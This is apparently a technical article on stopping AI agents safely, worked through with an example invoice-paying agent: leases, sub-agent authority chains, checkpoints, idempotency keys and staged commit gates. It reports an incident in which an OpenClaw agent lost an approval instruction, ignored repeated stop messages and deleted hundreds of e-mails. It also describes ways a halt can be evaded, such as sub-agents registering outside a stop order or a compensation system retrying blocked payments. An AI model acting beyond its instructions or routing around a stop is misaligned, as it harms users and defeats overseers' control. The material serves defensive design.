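
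Narrow permissions do not remove every risk. Help Net Security notes that an agent with appropriate access can still come across a malicious instruction in an outside document.

### Leases

A lease is a permission that expires after a fixed time unless someone renews it. Revoking a permission works only once a message arrives, but a lease expires without one. The agent therefore loses its authority if renewals stop, whether because an operator stopped them or because a cable broke.

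For the invoice agent, a lease could work as follows:

1. The gateway asks a central control service for a lease of length D.
2. The service checks whether anyone has ordered the agent to stop. If not, it grants the lease.
3. Before each payment, the gateway checks that the lease is still valid.
4. The gateway requests a renewal before the lease runs out. After a stop order, the service refuses.

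No new payment can then start later than

D + d

after the service has recorded the stop order, where d is the longest delay between the gateway's check and the payment leaving. This holds even if the gateway never hears about the order. The gateway must count D from the moment it asked for the lease, because counting from the reply would add the network's delay to the limit. It also needs a clock that the agent can't change.

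Automatic renewal of a lease shows that the connection works and that nobody has ordered a stop, but not that anyone is paying attention. The dead man's pedal in the train at Waterfall had the same weakness, because the driver's slumped body held it down. Asking a clerk to confirm every 35 seconds would be absurd, but the company could put the short automatic lease inside a long one that a person renews each morning, so that a forgotten agent would stop within a day.

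Companies can also put an expiry time on the credentials themselves. In IT Brew's *Why an AI 'kill switch' is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular recommends time-bound credentials, which cloud services already offer, so that "agents don't operate in perpetuity". The service that accepts the credential enforces the expiry, so it also stops a tool that bypasses the gateway. But if the bank's shortest-lived credential lasts an hour, that tool can keep making payments for up to an hour.

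Shorter leases make halts faster but require more renewals. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents and each makes one attempt to renew per lease. Renewing every 35 seconds, which is also the maximum delay in OpenAI's Control Room, produces

10,000 / 35 ≈ 286 requests a second

and renewing every five seconds produces 10,000 / 5 = 2,000. If one attempt in 10,000 fails for some ordinary reason, such as a lost message, some agents will also halt when nobody wanted them to.

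| Length of lease | Renewal requests per second | False halts per hour | Payments one invoice agent can start after a stop order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 286 | 103 | 7 |
| 5 seconds | 2,000 | 720 | 1 |

The number of requests is manageable, since Khan's small gate handled about 12,000 submissions a second. A five-second lease is pointless for an agent that makes one payment every five seconds, because checking each payment with the control service would take no more requests. Leases are more useful for agents that act many times a second.

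False halts are the more serious drawback, but the company can avoid most of them by renewing leases early. If a lease lasts 35 seconds and the gateway tries to renew it every ten, three attempts in a row must fail before the agent stops. Renewing the leases of all 10,000 agents this often takes 1,000 requests a second and, if failures are independent, would result in one false halt across all the agents in about thirty years.

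But failures often aren't independent. If the control service goes down for less than 20 seconds, every agent still makes a successful attempt in time. If it is down for more than 30 seconds, all 10,000 agents stop, and some will leave calls with unknown outcomes. The company has to run the control service as carefully as the agents' own work, or accept longer leases and slower halts.

The right choice depends on how much harm a false halt would do. A supplier with thirty days to wait for payment won't notice a ten-minute interruption, but staff on payday might. An agent that stopped only because its lease ran out could reasonably resume by itself once the service confirms that nobody has ordered a stop. After an ordered stop, the service should refuse every renewal until an authorised person lifts the order. Having agents wait for random intervals before they reconnect also helps, because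 10,000 requests arriving at once could bring the service down again.

### Stopping the sub-agents

Suppose the invoice agent has a sub-agent that emails requests for missing tax numbers. The sub-agent runs in its own process, calls the model separately and has its own key to the mail server, so killing the invoice agent doesn't stop it. Once killed, the invoice agent can no longer send the sub-agent a command to terminate.

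Safin and Balta classify delegation as a tactic that raises autonomy, because a sub-agent takes over work that would otherwise go to a person. They warn that a sub-agent's errors are harder to attribute than a person's, and that its scope matters as much as the lead agent's. Halting an agent that delegates requires three rules.

**A sub-agent's authority comes from its parent agent.** A sub-agent gets its credentials only through a request made under its parent's identity, and the control service records the link between the two. Only a person can start an agent that has no parent, because otherwise a sub-agent could register as a new agent and escape a stop order.

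**It never exceeds the parent's.** In symbols,

allowed(child) ⊆ allowed(parent)

The tax-number agent may read supplier records and send e-mail, but it may not make payments. Budgets also need a limit on what sub-agents can spend in total. If an agent may spend 5,000 euros a day and gives each of ten sub-agents the same limit, no sub-agent exceeds its parent's limit, but together they can spend 50,000 euros a day. The control service should therefore subtract each sub-agent's allotment from the parent's budget.

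A sub-agent's authority ends when its parent's does. The gateway can enforce this by checking the whole chain before each action: the sub-agent, the invoice agent above it and the clerk's task above that. If any of them has a stop flag, the gateway refuses the action. A stop then takes the same time to reach an agent at any depth. The control service should sign the chain so that a sub-agent can't leave out its parent.

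Leases can enforce the third rule too, but they need care. Suppose each agent grants its own children leases of 35 seconds. After a stop order, the invoice agent's lease may have 35 seconds left. Just before it expires, the agent renews its sub-agent's lease for another 35, and the sub-agent then does the same for a helper of its own. The helper can go on acting for

35 + 35 + 35 = 105 seconds

after the order. If no child's lease may outlast its parent's, the limit stays at 35 seconds however many levels there are.

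A useful sub-agent will sometimes lose its work because its parent crashed. A person can assign a long job to a new parent, which is safer than letting the job run without one.

Deriving many identities from one source also creates a shared weakness. In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their identities, a blueprint holds the login credentials and each agent identity holds its own permissions. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) points out that someone who compromises a blueprint's credentials may affect every agent identity under it. The company should guard the blueprint more closely than any single agent, and use separate blueprints for agents that make payments and agents that only read.

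### Work handed to another company

All three rules partly fail if the invoice agent outsources the search for tax numbers to a verification service that has its own agent, model provider and keys.

If the outside agent needs to write results into the supplier register, the company can issue it a short-lived key derived from the invoice agent's lease. The rules apply to that key, so when the invoice agent stops, the company's gateway refuses further changes to the register, whatever the outside agent does.

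The service also has authority that doesn't come from the company. It can telephone suppliers, order paid searches from a public registry or hire another service, and the invoice agent was never allowed to do some of these things. The service keeps this authority after the invoice agent's ends. The company can send a cancellation, but the service may ignore it or not read it until the next morning. The company also can't recall the supplier data it sent with the request.

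IT Brew raises the related question of whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should be able to press the stop button when a company buys software with AI built in. In the same article, Jason Rebholz of Evoke Security advises companies to control their own agents and keep outside agents from abusing their systems. For the invoice company, this suggests several precautions:

- It asks the service for information and carries out any resulting change itself, through its own gateway.
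- It sends ten suppliers at a time instead of the whole register, so that a halt leaves at most ten requests outstanding.
- It never gives the service a key that outlasts the request.
- Its contract requires the service to stop within a stated time and to report what it has already done.

The last item gives the company a legal claim but no enforcement point. The company should therefore leave the service's own actions out of E, the set of effects it promises its halt will prevent, and list them separately for the person who has to clean up. For example, if the company gave the service a batch of invoices to pay using the service's own bank access, the company's halt would no longer cover those payments.

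### What narrow limits cost

Every limit that contains the damage from a fault will occasionally block legitimate work. Suppose 300 invoices have piled up over a long weekend. An agent that could clear them in 25 minutes will need more than four hours if it is limited to 60 payments in any hour, and a few suppliers may be paid late.

Limits on single payments create extra approval requests instead. If one invoice in ten exceeds 1,000 euros, the clerk has about five to approve each hour, which takes 15 minutes at three minutes each. If the company lowers the limit to 200 euros and half the invoices exceed it, the clerk faces 25 requests an hour, or 75 minutes of work. The clerk will start approving without reading, and the limit will no longer protect the company. Safin and Balta similarly warn that an agent that refers too many cases to people, or refers them too vaguely, loses its users'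 trust.

There are few measurements of these drawbacks. The closest come from tests of Progent, in which task completion fell by up to seven percentage points and 6% of rule changes prompted a request for approval. The tests used simulated tasks and rules that restricted tools and their arguments, so we can infer little from them about limits on money, time or delegation.

A company can measure how much extra work limits create for its own agent by starting with tight ones and having a person review what the gateway refuses. If the clerk has properly checked and approved all of the last 200 payments between 1,000 and 1,500 euros, raising the limit to 1,500 would save work at a risk the company can estimate. The document system's designers similarly waited for the classifier to improve before removing the checkpoint.

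## Memory and what survives a halt

When a company stops its invoice agent, the agent's unfinished work remains stored in several places. Some of what remains can restart the work without anyone deciding to, and some can cause the next run to make the same mistake.

### Six kinds of state

| State | Example for the invoice agent | Does ending the process clear it? | Can it restart the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
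| The model's current input | Instructions, the history so far and the open invoice | Yes, unless the harness also saves a transcript | No, but a harness can rebuild the input from a transcript |
| Long-term memory | A note that supplier 88 has changed banks | No | No, but it influences every later run that reads it |
| Checkpoint | "Invoice 1042 approved, not yet paid" | No | Yes, once a person or program loads it |
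| Work files | A half-finished list of payments | No, unless they are in a temporary sandbox | Not by themselves, but a new run may continue the list |
| Queue | Eight invoices waiting for a free worker program | Only if the queue exists solely inside that process | Yes, any program that reads the queue can take the next item |
| Scheduled jobs | A payment run every Friday at nine | Rarely | Yes, at the set time |

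OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own computers and instruct through chat apps, keeps most of these. According to OpenClaw's documentation, a background process stores each conversation on disk and rebuilds the model's input from it. According to OpenClaw's *Cron jobs (Gateway scheduler)*, the same process contains the scheduler, which saves its jobs so that a restart doesn't lose them. Killing the process therefore stops the scheduled jobs only until someone restarts it.

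Reopening a program can also start a task that someone closed it to prevent. Willison (2026) quotes a limitation of the scheduled tasks that Anthropic announced for its Cowork agent in February 2026. If the app is closed at the scheduled time, Cowork skips the task and runs it automatically when the app reopens. A user who closes the app to prevent a faulty task, then reopens it to find out what went wrong, could start that task.

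### Instructions lost in a summary

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When the history of a long task approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which a language model usually writes. Developers call this compaction.

OpenClaw's default settings start compaction when fewer than 20,000 tokens of room remain (a token is a word or part of one) and keep roughly the latest 20,000 tokens word for word. Suppose a model's input holds 200,000 tokens and the agent is reading e-mails of 500 tokens each. Compaction then starts after about

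180,000 / 500 = 360 e-mails

and only the last 40 remain in full. An instruction from the start of the conversation survives only if the summary includes it. The next compaction summarises that summary together with newer messages, so the instruction can also disappear later.

A stop rule in the model's input can disappear in this way without anyone revoking it. High compliance rates, such as those Biyani and colleagues measured, don't prevent this, because a model can't comply with a rule that is no longer in its input.

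On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a loss. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to take no action until she told it to. In a post that Willison reproduced, she wrote that this had worked well on a small test inbox, but that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. During compaction, the agent lost her instruction and began deleting e-mails in bulk.

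Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had deleted hundreds of e-mails before she stopped it by killing all the processes on that computer.

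This account comes from Yue's own posts and the screenshot, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records it as her report. Compaction is a plausible cause, but she wasn't certain of it. When another user suggested that other instructions had encouraged the agent to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something. In either case, her approval rule was only text given to the model, and no other component enforced it.

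Her stop messages probably failed for a different reason. OpenClaw's software treats certain phrases as stop commands, but only when the message contains nothing else. Test version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", both of which Yue had sent, to the list of phrases (OpenClaw, 2026). Before that change, her messages presumably reached the model as ordinary conversation. Phrase matching works even if the model wouldn't follow the instruction, but someone in a panic may type a phrase that isn't on the list, which a stop button avoids.

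After the incident, the agent wrote the approval requirement into its own memory as a hard rule. VelvetShark, an OpenClaw maintainer, recommends keeping rules in files because they are less likely to disappear there than in the chat. But the model can still fail to follow the rule, and an agent that can write to its memory can also change it. VelvetShark adds that real safety still requires permission gates and tool restrictions. For Yue's task, a mail credential that allowed reading but not deleting would have been enough.

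### What a checkpoint restores

Developers save checkpoints so that a long task can continue after a crash instead of starting again. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined twelve systems that do this and found three main designs:

- Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI save their own records, including the conversation and the finished steps.
- Agents such as Cline and Hermes save the files they are working on.
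- E2B, a sandbox service, can save a whole sandbox with its files and running programs.

None of these designs restores the outside world, so a restored run combines the agent's old state with the world's current one. For example, restoring a checkpoint can bring back an approval for a supplier that a clerk has since removed from the register.

Restoring an agent can also leave its records out of step with its files. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, an agent repairs a vulnerable file, tests it and records that the tests passed. If a restore brings back the old file but keeps the test result, the agent may submit the vulnerable version as tested. Wu and colleagues tested five systems on 347 recorded benchmark tasks and found that recovery failures were common, although the kinds of failure differed between designs.

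Repeated restores can weaken a check whose outcome is partly random. Suppose a model screens invoices and catches a particular forgery 90% of the time. If the process crashes before it saves a negative verdict, the restored run screens the invoice again. Over ten independent attempts, the probability that the forgery passes at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

The harness should therefore save each verdict before doing anything else, and stop resuming after a few crashes.

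### Paying the same invoice twice

A restored run can also repeat an effect that has already happened:

1. The clerk approves a payment of 900 euros for invoice 1042, and the harness saves a checkpoint that reads "approved, not yet paid".
2. The agent sends the payment and the bank transfers the money.
3. An operator kills the process before the harness saves the bank's reply.
4. Someone restarts the agent, and the harness loads the checkpoint.
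5. The agent finds an approved, unpaid invoice and pays it again.

The supplier now has 1,800 euros, but the agent has recorded only one payment of 900. An abrupt halt is one of the most likely ways to cause this. With four payments in progress and a limit of 1,000 euros each, killing the harness and restoring the checkpoint could cost the company up to 4,000 euros.

Saving the reply sooner narrows the gap between steps 2 and 3 but can't close it, because the bank and the company's disk don't update in a single step. Some frameworks also repeat work whose result they have already saved. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five agent frameworks continue after an interruption. When Khan killed a LangGraph process, the resumed run repeated a completed task even though its result was on disk, but after a pause for approval, LangGraph used the saved result. According to CrewAI's documentation,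 a restore does not repeat completed work, but in Khan's test it did. According to LlamaIndex's documentation, developers should expect repeats and make earlier steps safe to run again.

No two of the frameworks followed the same rules. A company that moved its invoice agent from one framework to another could therefore start making duplicate payments without changing the payment code.

Approvals can also take effect more than once. When Khan had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph run at once, every process carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. With four processes, a 900-euro payment approved once could be made four times, for a total of 3,600 euros. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in a shared store before it continues, and only one process can claim it.

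In another test, Khan resumed the same LangGraph checkpoint twice, first with "yes" and then with "no". LangGraph applied the "yes" both times. A clerk who restores a checkpoint to reverse an approval could therefore see the payment go out anyway. Khan traces this to a design choice that makes it harmless to send the same answer twice. The test code was still private when the paper appeared, so outside researchers had had little chance to check the results.

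### Idempotency keys

The usual protection against a double payment is an idempotency key, a fixed identifier that lets the receiver recognise a repeated request. The harness sends the key with the payment, and the bank stores it with the outcome. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored outcome and makes no new transfer.

As with SoundGate's duplicate check, this works only if the repeated request carries the same key, which depends on where the key comes from:

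| Source of the key | Key before the crash | Key after the restore | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents a reference | 7f3a | c21e | Paid twice |
| The harness computes it from the whole request, including the model's wording | From "Invoice 1042, March" | From "Inv. 1042 (March)" | Paid twice |
| The harness uses the number it gave the invoice on arrival | 1042 | 1042 | Paid once |

Conventional programs usually repeat a request exactly, but a language model tends to write a slightly different one. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a simulated bank that recognised duplicates by their reference number, then restored the agent to a point before a transfer. The agent made a duplicate transfer in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Always choosing the model's most likely output would not reliably prevent this, because small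 rounding differences in the hardware can still change the text.

Zheng and colleagues also found that restoring an agent from a checkpoint can give it back a single-use approval that it used after the checkpoint was saved. A simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again in both trials, but a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected it.

These were small tests with one model and simulated services, but Zheng and colleagues also collected reports of repeated tool calls and similar problems from twelve agent frameworks. Their proposed remedy, ACRFence, would keep a record outside the agent of every irreversible call. After a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with that record. If the new call meant the same thing as a recorded one, ACRFence would return the old result. If it differed, ACRFence would block it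 until someone explicitly started a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues had not built ACRFence, and they acknowledge that the second model could misjudge a call.

If the company can number its invoices before the agent reads them, it doesn't need a model's judgement. The key should leave out anything the model writes. Then, if the restored run submits a payment of 950 euros instead of 900, the key stays the same and the bank can refuse the mismatched payment. If the company pays an invoice in instalments, ordinary code can add the instalment number from the purchase order to the key.

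The key protects the company only if the bank supports keys and stores them long enough. If the bank deletes keys after a day, a company that halts on Friday and resumes on Monday could send the payment again. The company should ask the bank whether the payment went through before repeating it. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, explain what can go wrong if it doesn't. Repeating the payment may pay the supplier twice, assuming success may leave the supplier unpaid, and requesting a refund may return money the company never sent.

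For many tools, the harness has no standard way to find out whether it can safely repeat a call. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools on servers in the official Model Context Protocol registry. The protocol's standard labels give only coarse hints about each tool and can't fully describe how to recognise a repeated call or look up its outcome. The invoice company has to get this information from the bank's documentation and write it into the adapter.

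### Rules for what the agent keeps

The company should store the agent's stop flag, spending totals and list of used approvals where the agent cannot write and where restoring a checkpoint cannot overwrite them. Suppose the agent has made five payments of 900 euros under a daily limit of 5,000. If the running total is part of the agent's checkpoint and someone restores the version from after the third payment, the total falls from 4,500 euros to 2,700. The agent can then make two more payments, which brings the real total to 6,300 euros. If the stop flag is in the same checkpoint, the restore also resets it to "not stopped" when the halt came after the third payment.

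Entries in long-term memory need a source and an expiry date. Nowaczyk recommends recording where each entry came from and keeping temporary notes separate from lasting knowledge. An entry might read "supplier 88 has changed banks; source: invoice 1042; expires in 30 days". If the invoice turns out to be forged, the operator can delete everything that came from it before the agent runs again. The harness, rather than the model, should attach the source, because a forged invoice could cause the model to record a false source. A note that combines several documents needs to list them all as sources, so one forgery may eventually make a large part of the memory suspect.

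A halt should also freeze queues and schedules. Each worker program and scheduler can check the stop flag before it takes a job, as the gateway does before a payment. Freezing the waiting jobs is better than deleting them, because they include legitimate invoices and may show what went wrong. The operator has to cancel payments in the bank's queue separately.

Someone also needs to decide whether to run jobs that came due during the halt. Nous Research's *Cron Internals* describes how the Hermes agent's scheduler either runs each occurrence of a recurring job or logs why it skipped it. The scheduler also moves a job's next start time forward before running it, so a job that crashes the program doesn't start again at every restart. After an ordered stop, a person should review the missed payment runs before any of them starts.

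Resumption needs fresh authorisation because the old permissions may be the reason for the halt. OpenClaw applies part of this rule to scheduled work: when it creates a new isolated session for a job, it drops the elevated permissions of the previous one. OpenClaw's *Automations* adds that a job's saved access setting grants nothing by itself, since the permissions in force when the job runs still apply. For the invoice agent, resumption could go like this:

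1. The gateway continues to refuse payments while the harness loads its state.
2. Ordinary code uses the idempotency keys to ask the bank about every payment with an unknown outcome.
3. The code rebuilds the list of unpaid invoices from the bank's answers and the company's database, and discards the list in the checkpoint.
4. The clerk reviews any approvals from before the halt and grants new ones where they are still correct.
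5. Once management has agreed to a restart, the control service issues a new lease.

After an ordinary crash with no stop order, the company could reasonably skip step 4 for unused approvals whose supplier records haven't changed.

### Stateless and persistent agents

A designer could avoid many of these problems by making the agent stateless, so it starts each invoice with no memory of earlier ones. A false note from a forged invoice then can't influence later work, and an operator has no old conversation to restore. Hermes already starts each scheduled job without the earlier conversation.

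The invoice agent would lose little work, because its scope allows 20 model requests per invoice and a halt wastes at most that many for each invoice in progress. But it would no longer learn that one supplier always puts the tax number on the second page, and it might ask the clerk the same question every month. A coding agent that works on one problem for days would lose much more if it had to start again after every interruption.

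A stateless agent also depends on other systems to prevent repeated actions. If it crashes after paying invoice 1042 and restarts the task, it has no record of the payment, so the database, the gateway and the bank's stored key have to prevent a second one.

Persistent state is also valuable as evidence. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, point out that an agent's state is spread across conversations, files, databases and outside services. They argue that a system should store completed work and its supporting evidence so that people can reconstruct and audit it without the model's temporary input. Their own agent writes its results to a workspace that only allows additions, and it leaves failed attempts out of its memory so that they don't mislead later steps. However, an investigator may need the failed attempts most.

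The company can get most of both benefits by keeping the evidence separate from the agent's memory. The invoice agent starts fresh for each invoice and can read a short file of supplier notes that a clerk has approved. The harness saves the full history to a store that the agent can neither read nor change. The store has to keep that history until any investigation ends. By default, OpenClaw removes the sessions of isolated scheduled runs after 24 hours, so someone who starts investigating a Friday run on Monday may find only a brief run history. A stop order should therefore also suspend automatic deletion.

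## Staging effects and gating the commit

A restored agent can pay an invoice twice because each payment goes out as soon as the gateway allows it. A designer can have the gateway record each effect and hold it until it passes a final check, called a commit gate. If the operator halts the agent before that check, the payment has not gone out, so nobody has to recover the money.

### Classes of effect

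Staging matters most for the effects that are hardest to undo.

| Class | What it takes to undo | Example from the invoice agent | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The company restores the earlier state itself | A change to a supplier's record | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the changed record |
| Compensable | A second action offsets the effect | A payment that an honest supplier sends back | Fees, a delay and two entries on the bank statement |
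| Irreversible | Nothing undoes it | An e-mail that the supplier has read | The supplier knows what it said |

The class depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. An honest supplier will return a mistaken payment but a thief won't, so if the company halts the agent because of a forged invoice, it should treat every payment as irreversible.

These classes don't show whether an action can be safely repeated or whether its order matters. Trofimov and Novikov point out that deleting a record twice does no more harm than deleting it once, but deleting it before an update gives a different result from deleting it after. Adding ten euros to a balance can happen in any order, but repeating it changes the result. The software that connects a tool to the gate also needs information about both properties.

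### Stage, validate, then commit or abort

The idea comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, defined a transaction as a change of state that happens completely or not at all, survives failures, and takes the data from one correct state to another. When a bank moves money between two accounts, for example, its database either subtracts from one and adds to the other, or does neither.

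A database can undo a half-finished change because it logs what it has done, but it can't undo the sending of a letter. Virginia Tech's *The Transaction Concept*, a set of lecture slides on Gray's paper, therefore distinguishes protected actions, which the system logs so that it can undo them, from real actions, which it defers until the transaction commits. The invoice agent's payments and e-mails are real actions.

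With staging, the agent would handle an invoice like this:

1. Stage. The agent calls its tools as usual. The gateway writes the change to the supplier's record into a private copy, and puts the payment and the e-mail in an outbox, a list of effects waiting for release.
2. Validate. Once the agent has finished with the invoice, the commit gate checks the whole group. It checks that the supplier and the invoice exist, that the policy allows the payment, that a person has approved it if necessary, and that nobody has set the stop flag.
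3. Commit or abort. If every check passes, the gate releases the effects. Otherwise it discards the private copy and empties the outbox.

Checking the calls as a group catches mistakes that checking each call alone would miss. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent with a travel budget of 1,500 euros books a flight for 900 and a hotel for 700 at the same time. Both bookings succeed, for a total of 1,600. The agent can cancel the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. A commit gate would have added up the two prices before the agent bought anything.

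Sun and colleagues apply the same principle to agents in general, making effects visible only after validation succeeds. Their validation relies partly on a language model's confidence in its own decisions, which may catch poor work. But ordinary code has to check the stop flag, or the halt would again depend on a model.

Holding every effect until the end is impractical for long tasks. A long database transaction ties up data that shorter ones need. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting such a transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga, that commit separately. If the saga can't finish, the system runs compensating transactions to amend the steps that have already committed. After a failure at the third step, it usually compensates the second step and then the first. In the meantime, other people and programs can see the early steps and act on them.

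The main weakness of compensation is that cancelling a booking or requesting a refund is itself a new effect, so a halt that blocks all effects also blocks the cleanup. The company can exempt compensations from the halt, or leave the saga half finished until a person allows them to run. Waiting is safer if someone may have tampered with the agent, since they could use a "refund" to steal money by sending it to the wrong account. A group of effects that is still staged when the halt arrives avoids this problem, because discarding it changes nothing outside the system.

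### The halt and the order of release

Suppose the agent has staged its three effects for invoice 1042 (900 euros). The gate releases the record update first, then the payment, then the e-mail. The update marks the invoice "payment being sent", and ordinary code changes this to "paid" when the bank confirms the payment.

| When the halt takes effect | Company's record | Bank | Supplier | Work left for the clerk |
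|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before staging | Unpaid | No payment | Has heard nothing | None |
| After staging, before the commit | Unpaid | No payment | Has heard nothing | Discard the staged effects |
| After the record update | "Payment being sent" | No payment | Has heard nothing | Check with the bank and reset the record |
| After the payment | "Paid", or "payment being sent" if the bank's reply is missing | 900 euros paid | Has the money but no confirmation | Check the record and send the e-mail |
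| After the e-mail | "Paid" | 900 euros paid | Has the money and the confirmation | None, unless the invoice was wrong |

The gate could release three effects in six different orders, but two rules leave only this one:

- The record update comes before the payment. If the payment went first, a halt between the two would leave the money gone and the invoice marked unpaid, and a restarted agent might pay it again.
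- The payment comes before the e-mail. Otherwise the supplier might ship goods because of a payment that never arrives.

The record's wording also matters because, if the first release marked the invoice "paid", a halt just afterwards would leave the supplier unpaid and the clerk with no reason to check. For the same reason, it seems sensible in other tasks to record an intention before acting on it, release effects that are easy to undo before those that aren't, and leave messages about other effects until last.

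The gate should check the stop flag before every release. If it checks only at the start of a commit, a group of forty payments will continue after the stop order. Small groups also help, because with one invoice per group, a halt in the middle of a commit leaves only one invoice half processed.

Staging can also give the company time to notice a fault. In the earlier example, the agent started 396 payments before the stop order. If the gate had held each payment for an hour, none of them would have gone out, and the operator could have discarded them all. A supplier with thirty-day payment terms would hardly notice the extra hour. The hold doesn't help with faults that take longer than an hour to find.

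### What Atomix, RAC and Cordon hold back

Three research systems apply these ideas to agents. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, February 2026) holds back effects according to their class. *Robust Agent Compensation* (RAC; Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, May 2026) takes the saga approach, which holds nothing back and compensates after a failure. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) stages both local changes and outside effects.

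| | Atomix | RAC | Cordon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it holds back | Irreversible effects, and others that can easily wait | Nothing | Local changes and outside effects |
| When effects take place | Reversible ones immediately, the rest at the commit | Immediately | When the whole task passes validation |
| What it needs for each tool | An adapter that states the effect's class and the data it touches, with a way to undo it where one exists | A second tool that reverses the first | A description of what the tool reads, changes and sends |
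| What a halt before the commit leaves outside | Reversible effects that have already run | Everything done so far | Nothing, for the tools it covers |

Atomix lets reversible effects take place immediately, which is practical but complicates a halt. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then tries to send a confirmation e-mail. The agent receives real confirmations for the bookings, but Atomix holds the e-mail and reports it to the agent as queued. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the e-mail. But a halt before the commit would leave real bookings for someone to cancel.

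Atomix also prevents one group of effects from relying on data that another is about to change. Each group T has a number e(T) from a counter. For every resource r, such as one supplier's record, Atomix keeps a frontier, which may rise to a given number only after every lower-numbered group that touches r has finished. T can commit when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T)

for every resource r that it has read or will change. Suppose group 17 changes supplier 88's bank account and group 18 pays supplier 88. Group 18 has to wait for group 17. If group 17 commits its change, the account number that group 18 read is out of date, so Atomix aborts group 18 and retries it with the new number. A payment to another supplier doesn't wait for either.

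Cordon also tracks how information moves through a task. Chen and colleagues describe an agent investigating an outage that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message. Each step is reasonable, but the message could reveal the key, even in a form that a search for the exact key would miss. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, and checks this chain before releasing the message.

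Cordon's recovery rules are suitably cautious when someone halts it by killing its process. It automatically aborts a task that was staged but shows no sign of having run. If commands had partly run, it leaves the case for a person. It doesn't resend an external effect that may already have been sent unless it has evidence that the earlier attempt did not complete.

RAC is the easiest to add to an existing agent because the agent's code doesn't have to change. It logs every tool call. When one fails, RAC retries it, then asks a language model for an alternative tool, and finally reverses all the earlier calls, starting with those that depend on others. To find the reversing tool, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", it looks in the developer's settings, then in the tool's description, and then asks a language model.

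If RAC finds no reversing tool for a call, it treats the call as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every harmless tool, such as one that prints text, would disrupt normal work. With the invoice agent, RAC could therefore report a clean rollback even though the supplier has already read the confirmation.

RAC could also work against a halt. If the gateway refuses a payment because of a stop order, RAC will probably treat the refusal as a failure. It would then retry, look for another way to pay, and issue compensations. A company that uses RAC should have the gateway return a distinct "stopped" response that switches this behaviour off.

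### What the experiments found

Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether Atomix stops e-mails that should not be sent. They interrupted a workflow in five ways, including a tool failure, a timeout and a refused commit, and ran each case 100 times.

| Method | E-mails wrongly sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
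| Restoring a checkpoint and running again | 200 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix with the e-mail wrongly classified | 300 |

Sagas did badly because no second action can unsend an e-mail. Two older methods did as well as Atomix once the researchers had written code to hold back this particular tool. Atomix needs less code, about 17 lines per tool compared with roughly 50 and 30 for those methods. The last row shows that the gate protects only effects that someone has classified correctly.

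Atomix also doesn't check whether an effect makes sense. In another test, it committed all 22 invalid requests without a validation check, and none once Mohammadi and colleagues added one.

Atomix had a less clear advantage in recovering from faults. On 30 simulated retail customer-service tasks with GPT-4.1, each tool call had a 30% chance of failing. The agent completed 57% of the tasks cleanly with Atomix and 53% when it restored checkpoints, which is a statistical tie. With the six other methods, including no protection, it completed between 0% and 7%. When faults came in bursts at a lower average rate, Atomix completed 20 tasks and an unprotected agent completed 18. Atomix's advantage in recovery therefore depends heavily on the pattern of faults, but it was much better than checkpoints at holding back e-mails.

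RAC's results come from only three runs per problem, mostly with Gemini 2.5 Flash. It succeeded on 97% of airline and 100% of retail customer-service tasks, compared with 82% and 90% for the same kind of agent without it. SagaLLM, an earlier system that plans the whole task in advance and runs compensating actions if the plan fails, scored 97% and 98%. Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could run it, so the comparison may not be entirely fair to it.

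One of their harder problems closely resembles a halt mid-task. The agent books flights for three people, but the third booking always fails and the agent has to cancel the first two. RAC succeeded in two of three runs, SagaLLM in one and the plain agents in none. With the stronger model GPT-5.4, every method failed in all three runs, and Perera and colleagues suspect hallucinations. In most of their tests, RAC relied on a language model to find the reversing tools, so the cleanup was not independent of the model. A company that uses RAC should specify these tools itself.

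Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks, each designed to end in a harmful effect. In one, a routine helper command quietly changes a sensitive configuration file. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Nine kinds of existing defence, each tested on five of the tasks, together stopped 14 in time, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

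All of these tasks were risky, so the perfect score doesn't measure false alarms. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, Cordon didn't reduce the number of completed tasks, which is encouraging. But Chen and colleagues designed both the system and the 45 tasks, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

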